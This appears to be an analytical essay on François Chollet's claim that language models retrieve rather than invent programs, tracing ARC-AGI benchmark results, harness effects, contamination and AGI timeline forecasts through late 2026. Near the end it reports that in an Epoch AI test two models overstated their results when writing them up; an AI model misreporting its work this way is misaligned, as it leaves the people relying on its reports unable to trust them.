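Some very small systems did surprisingly well. CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters and no pre-training, solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles by training for about 20 minutes on each puzzle separately. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with no neural network. These results support Chollet's view that scale isn't the only route to adaptation. But they also raise doubts about ARC as a test of general intelligence. CompressARC can do nothing except solve these puzzles, yet it would do very well on Chollet's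 formula for this range of tasks because it has almost no priors or experience to count against it.

### Signs of contamination

Keeping a benchmark's puzzles hidden stops models from memorizing the answers, but not from practicing on similar puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it sent the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colors. The model's reasoning still used ARC's color code, referring to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) conclude in *ARC Prize 2025* that ARC material was well represented in the model's training data. They could not tell whether this was deliberate or how much it had helped.

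Chollet and colleagues argue that this kind of overfitting requires some real ability, because the private puzzles have new rules and a model can benefit from the public ones only if it can adapt a little. They credit reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", a clear retreat from the claim that these models only fetch stored programs. They now claim that such models work reliably where pre-training has covered the domain and the task gives feedback that a program can check. They hold that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way.

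Contamination can't fully explain GPT-4o's results. Greenblatt's method, which used GPT-4o, scored 42% on public puzzles and 43% on semi-private ones. If the model had been reproducing memorized public solutions, it should have scored much higher on the public puzzles.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize released the third version in March 2026 and replaced the old format with small games on a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colors. The player gets a list of permitted actions but no rules and no stated goal. The player has to experiment to work out what the actions do, guess what counts as winning, and then plan. At least two people without special training had solved each of the 135 games.

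The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people needed on their first try. A system reaches 100% by finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. This scoring method is closer to Chollet's definition than anything in the first two versions, because wasted experience lowers the score. A system that scores 1% hasn't necessarily solved 1% of the levels.

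Scores in the spring were below 1%, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 of their runs, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the results. The models repeatedly mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Frogger. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to smash bricks. Opus won the first level of another game with a mistaken theory that a click would teleport its character, then kept using the theory on the second level and failed. These errors illustrate Chollet's view that a model applies the nearest stored program whether or not it fits.

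By July GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same semi-private games with the same harness. A harness is the software around the model that controls what information it receives and retains. With a different harness, Astra scored 99.9%. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

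### What the harness changed

ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Faisal's figures for newer models come from the results the foundation released on December 4.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
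| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | not given |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, rightly objects to the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because only Sol's score used the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise in two months.

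The article's title is exaggerated. An adapter that preserves a model's reasoning doesn't contain the rules of any game. People also remember what they were thinking one move earlier, and would play worse if they had to rely on a notepad. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes giving Sol the same two aids in July. Tripling Sol's standard score, whether 7.8% or the 13.3% it got on the public games, still gives less than half of Astra's score, so the model mattered as well as the memory.

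In other harnesses, the human designers supply more of the strategy. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues made models write each game's rules as a program, test it against everything seen so far and use it to plan. This reached 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95% with Sol, without changing the models' weights. The figures are slightly inflated because the team reran games that scored below 80 with a second model or setting and kept the better result. The strategy the designers supplied was close to the program synthesis that Chollet had been recommending for years.

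### How much of the retrieval claim survives

Astra seems to have arrived at a similar strategy without such a harness. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had argued for nearly a decade that AI needed symbolic models of the world, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, that he expected it to work best where answers can be checked, and that success on ARC wasn't proof of AGI.

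Marcus can fairly say that explicit symbols turned out to be useful. It is unclear whether engineers have to build the symbolic part separately. They don't have to if Astra is a language model that learned to write rules down, but outsiders know little about how it works, as Marcus complains.

This result makes it very hard to maintain Chollet's original claim that language models fetch programs and never build them. The model worked out unknown games in fewer moves than most people across nearly all the levels of a hidden set, which means it was adapting on the spot. That looks like the critical mass of cases he asked for, at least for small puzzle games.

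Chollet's defenders can say that he was right about static models and that test-time adaptation supplied what they lacked. This fits the results up to 2024 well, but it fits Astra's less well. Scores were 1–2% without Cole's method and 35% with it, while GPT-4o scored 5% alone and 43% with Greenblatt's search. In 2024 Chollet complained that a frozen model "is not actually learning anything on the fly." Cole's method addressed this by changing the weights, and Greenblatt's by adding an interpreter. Astra's weights presumably stay frozen during a game, so it has to keep whatever it learns in its running record of moves and thoughts. Constantin notes that with the adapter it scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", so it didn't need to deliberate at length before each move either. If this counts as test-time adaptation, then a frozen language model with a good memory is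 capable of it.

Astra may also have practiced on many similar games. Scores rose sharply within months of the public games' release, as they would if developers had trained on imitations. Some of the gains needed no new training, since OpenAI tripled Sol's score by changing two settings. Without Astra's training data, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the rest came from practice. Testing Astra on games whose designers deliberately avoided ARC's format would help answer that.

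Chollet's newer claim about knowledge coverage is harder to interpret because it is unclear what it would mean for pre-training to "cover" a game that nobody has seen before. If general familiarity with puzzles and video games is enough, almost any task is covered and the claim rules out very little.

### Moving the goalposts

ARC-AGI-1 had been out for five years when o3 passed 85% on it. AI systems reached that level on the second version in less than two years and on the third in less than six months. Each time, ARC Prize had a harder test ready or in preparation, and a critic could reasonably ask whether any score would ever be high enough.

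Chollet replied in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On this view, new benchmarks are part of the method, and designers should keep making them until they can no longer think of such tasks. This is a fair reply about AGI, because he had never promised that solving one set of puzzles would be enough, and he had told Patel that ARC was imperfect before any model did well on it. It is a weaker reply about retrieval, because he had said what evidence would change his mind on that question. When much of that evidence arrived, he did change his mind, though he described the change as models acquiring search, which he had always said they needed.

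ARC-AGI-4 may make the reply harder to defend. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch it in the first quarter of 2027 and to target an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. The organizers acknowledge that AI can now work through open mathematical problems once someone has stated them formally, and they cite a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Most people can't do that, so to meet Chollet's own standard, the designers will have to find inventions that come easily to ordinary people but not to AI.

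## How the argument is used in forecasts of AI progress

Chollet's argument concerns what scaling produces, but people often cite it for what it implies about dates. If bigger models are no more intelligent than smaller ones, the reasoning goes, AGI is not near, however fast the scores rise. That conclusion needs at least two further premises, and a third if it is meant to reassure anyone:

- Developers do little except scale up pre-training.
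- The missing part, the ability to adapt to new tasks, is hard to add to a language model.
- AI cannot have very large effects without intelligence in Chollet's sense.

### Who has used it

Chollet himself said in the 2024 debate with Patel that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by "probably like 5-10 years." He blamed the company for ending the open publication of leading research and for a burst of hype that drew nearly everyone into language models, which he called an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. He said that in 2015 or 2016 a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, but progress was faster because they tried more directions.

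He didn't say how he arrived at five to ten years. The remark compares the real world with one in which OpenAI had acted differently, so it isn't a forecast and is compatible with AGI arriving in 2030 or in 2100. People still cite it as a judgment on language models. Afifi-Sabet made it TechRadar's quote of the day in October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra came out.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, where people debate how much money and effort AI risk deserves, people have mostly used the argument to support long timelines for AGI. One writer, in a detailed summary of the debate, sided with Chollet on most of the disputed points and also doubted that AI risk should have overwhelming priority. Another put the chance of near-term AGI well below 0.1%, partly because they thought language models wouldn't scale to it. But one commenter pointed out that the argument could also support short timelines.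 If computation and data aren't what is missing, developers may already have more than enough of both, and the one idea they lack could come at any time.

Forum writers often support Chollet with a survey from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In its March 2025 report, 76% of 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The question did not cover when AGI would arrive, so a respondent could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected AGI by 2028 from some new method. It also did not cover whether language models only retrieve stored programs, so someone who rejected Chollet's whole account could have given the same answer.

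"Current approaches" is also vague, since by March 2025 it might have meant only larger pre-training runs or might have included reasoning models. One Forum post reported that three quarters of experts doubted that scaling up *large language models* would lead to AGI, but the wording in the question was "current approaches". The survey is decent evidence that Chollet's pessimism about scaling was a mainstream view among researchers at the time, but weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

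### Whether developers only scale pre-training

Few of the people Chollet was arguing against believed that pre-training would be enough. Patel described friends who expected AGI within a couple of years but agreed that scaling was "not all you need". They thought pre-training gave a model a library of useful representations, much as skimming textbooks would, and that developers could then add the rest. One addition was reinforcement learning that rewards chains of reasoning that end in a correct answer. Another was to have the model discuss what it reads and then train it on that discussion, so that its weights store what it learned.

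Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a fuller version of this case the same month in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He added up the expected growth in computation and algorithmic efficiency, and separately counted "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. Examples are letting it reason step by step or giving it tools. In his view, models could work productively on a problem for the equivalent of only a few minutes, and fairly small changes in training might stretch that to months. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. This defines AGI by the work it does, which differs from Chollet's definition.

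Developers soon did what these forecasters expected. OpenAI released o1-preview three months after the debate. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, one of the participants recalls that o1 made him think the leading labs weren't too committed to their paradigm to innovate when existing methods stopped producing gains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". According to The Decoder, Chollet argued in 2025 that the field's shift toward test-time adaptation in 2024 had brought AI closer to human flexibility.

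Even if Chollet is right about the plateau in pre-training, forecasters can infer little from it about systems that developers have been improving in other ways since 2024.

### How hard the missing part was to add

Chollet and Patel's friends disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to add reasoning. Chollet called scaling the memory "the easy part", because it only takes more data, and the architecture for deliberate reasoning "the very hard and unobvious part". He said that memory and intelligence were separate components and that the field had only the memory. When Patel described the plan to add reasoning through reinforcement learning, Chollet answered that whether this would work was an empirical question.

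The answer came within six months with o3, which OpenAI had apparently trained much as Patel's friends proposed. Chollet and colleagues report that the defining theme of 2025 outside the large companies was the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly revises its solution to one task in response to feedback. They also count 1,455 teams and 90 papers in that year's contest, with nearly twice as many papers as the year before, so language models had not drawn all attention away from other research.

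Adding reinforcement learning did not immediately produce very large jumps in progress, though. Greenblatt writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had seen a reasonable case that greatly increasing it would let models finish eight-hour software tasks by that August. Labs did greatly increase it, but progress was only somewhat faster than before.

A defender of long timelines can also argue that the hard part is continual learning, the ability to keep learning permanently from experience. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, argues that language models lack this ability and that no amount of material in the prompt can really substitute for it. This is close to the other addition Patel's friends had in mind, writing lessons back into the weights. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a model can learn a small game without continual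 learning, but not that it could learn a profession that way over several years.

Even if AGI requires continual learning and nobody knows how to achieve it, we can't infer from that when AGI will arrive. If researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding a missing idea, they have a 41% chance of finding it within five years. If the yearly chance is 30%, the five-year chance is 83%. Chollet's complaint about OpenAI implies that the yearly chance fell because everyone was working on the same thing. The same commenter agrees with Alexander that researchers won't put their full effort into a new paradigm until scaling stops working, which would mean the yearly chance rises at that point. The claim that "AGI is not near" depends on the yearly chance being low, and nobody can measure it.

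### Automation without intelligence

Patel asked Chollet to suppose that companies recorded the screens of all their remote workers, trained a model on the recordings and replaced them all with it. He asked whether that would still be memorization if the model then produced trillions of dollars of output.

Chollet agreed that work could be automated as long as it didn't change. When Patel asked whether most jobs were like that, he said that people could potentially automate lots of things. He had been saying for years that scaling up deep learning would continue to bring benefits but would not lead to AGI. He sees no conflict between these claims because he considers automation different from intelligence.

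This is a large concession for anyone who uses the argument to predict that AI won't matter much in the near future. A system that relies on a very large memory can still replace workers, and it can still pose many of the dangers that make people care about when AGI will arrive. For example, a system that breaks into computer networks with stored techniques does as much damage as one that invents them, at least until the defenders change something. Chollet's argument implies a limit on what AI can do only where work changes faster than developers can retrain their models.

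Chollet thought programming was such a case because software engineers deal with novelty all the time. He told Patel that a boss who had unknowingly hired a language model would probably find out on the first day. If models could write software for problems they had never seen, he said, "you would not need software engineers anymore." He predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years.

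That forecast runs to June 2029, and the evidence so far doesn't settle it. Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But their paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", and the figure covers many occupations, so it doesn't measure software engineering jobs specifically. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people couldn't review the code fast enough.

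A review bottleneck would help Chollet's prediction come true, but not necessarily for his reason. Companies may keep engineers to check the code and take responsibility for it, even when the model can handle a new problem. Demand for software could also rise as it gets cheaper. A fall in the number of engineers could simply mean that much of their work had been routine, so the number in 2029 would be weak evidence about whether models can deal with novelty.

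### Chollet's own predictions

Chollet gave no date for AGI in the 2024 debate, but he wasn't predicting a long wait. He said that those who merged deep learning with program search would make the most progress toward "near-term AGI". Most of his dated predictions are about things narrower than AGI, which makes them easier to check.

| When | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Skeptical that a language model would reach 80% on ARC within a year | o3 scored 87.5% six months later |
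| June 2024 | More software engineers in five years | Due in June 2029 |
| December 2024 | o3 would score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 | The cheaper version scored about 4% in partial testing |
| February 2026 | Models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year | Astra scored 99.9% in September |

He was right about what an existing model couldn't do but underestimated how soon later models would be able to do it. He had said that the ARC-AGI-3 estimate depended on how much developers targeted the benchmark. ARC Prize made a related mistake when it expected models to need substantially more exploration than people even in games they solved. Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline.

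After Astra's release, Chollet wrote that the progress it represented "happened about 2x faster than I anticipated," according to a commenter who quoted his post in kibae's Hacker News discussion *GPT-6 Astra*. He had expected ARC-AGI-3 to last about a year, and it lasted about six months. He added that the speed of progress would surprise many people and that the new models would challenge views people had formed by using older ones. Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that he took the speed of the rise in scores as a sign of rapid progress in agentic capabilities, the ability to pursue a goal through a series of actions.

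Some coverage turned this into a statement about AGI. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), drawing on The Decoder, reported that Chollet had brought his AGI forecast forward, without giving the old or new date. He may well have done so, but the quoted words are about how long one benchmark lasted, and halving that time doesn't halve the time to AGI. ARC Prize, whose post Chollet reviewed, called Astra a "step-function change" but declined to call it AGI, noting that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

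### Evidence from late 2026

METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon now doubles about every 110 days. Greenblatt had put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

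Time horizons mainly measure skill. The tasks are largely software tasks, and their length doesn't directly measure how unfamiliar they are. Suppose a long task is a chain of one-hour steps. A model that completes each step half the time has a horizon of one hour. If its success rate on each step rises to 97.5%, its horizon grows to about 27 hours, even if every step is routine. Long tasks tend to contain surprises, so a model with no ability to adapt would probably get stuck, but the horizon doesn't distinguish that ability from reliability.

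One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to such trends by pointing to ARC-AGI-2, where a chart of the GPT models' scores would have been mostly flat. The objection was fair when it was made, but Latent Space reports that Astra scored 95% on that benchmark.

Mathematics bears more directly on novelty. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder took the 100 open problems that mathematicians' papers mention most and found that 32 had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Choosing problems by how often papers mention them kept AI companies from picking the ones their models happened to solve. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade, so easy searches for counterexamples don't explain the wave either.

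No training data contains the solution to an open problem. A proof may still combine known techniques, but in 2024 Chollet described building a new procedure from known pieces as the harder kind of reasoning. Even Patel, who was arguing the other side, said at the time that models were too small to come up with new theorems as the smartest people do. The count doesn't measure efficiency, however. These models have trained on far more mathematics than any mathematician has studied, and by Chollet's formula that exposure lowers their score. Mathematics also suits his newer, narrower claim, since pre-training covers it well and a program can check the proofs.

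The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached the opposite conclusion to Chollet's followers. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gives a unanimous forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts are not evidence about whether models can handle novel problems. Their main support is an estimate that AI already speeds up research at one lab, and skill alone could do that if models write the code and run the experiments while people supply the ideas. But faster research also makes people more likely to find whatever is missing, so even models that only retrieve programs could bring AGI closer.

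To replace researchers altogether, models would also need to come up with new ideas. Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether they can in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results when they wrote them up.

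This is the best recent evidence for Chollet's side, because the models lacked only the new idea. They knew the field thoroughly and could run experiments to see what worked, so neither missing knowledge nor a lack of feedback easily explains the result. However, the evidence covers only one method and two models, and most human researchers wouldn't have invented that method either. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results can't show whether they would have thought of it.
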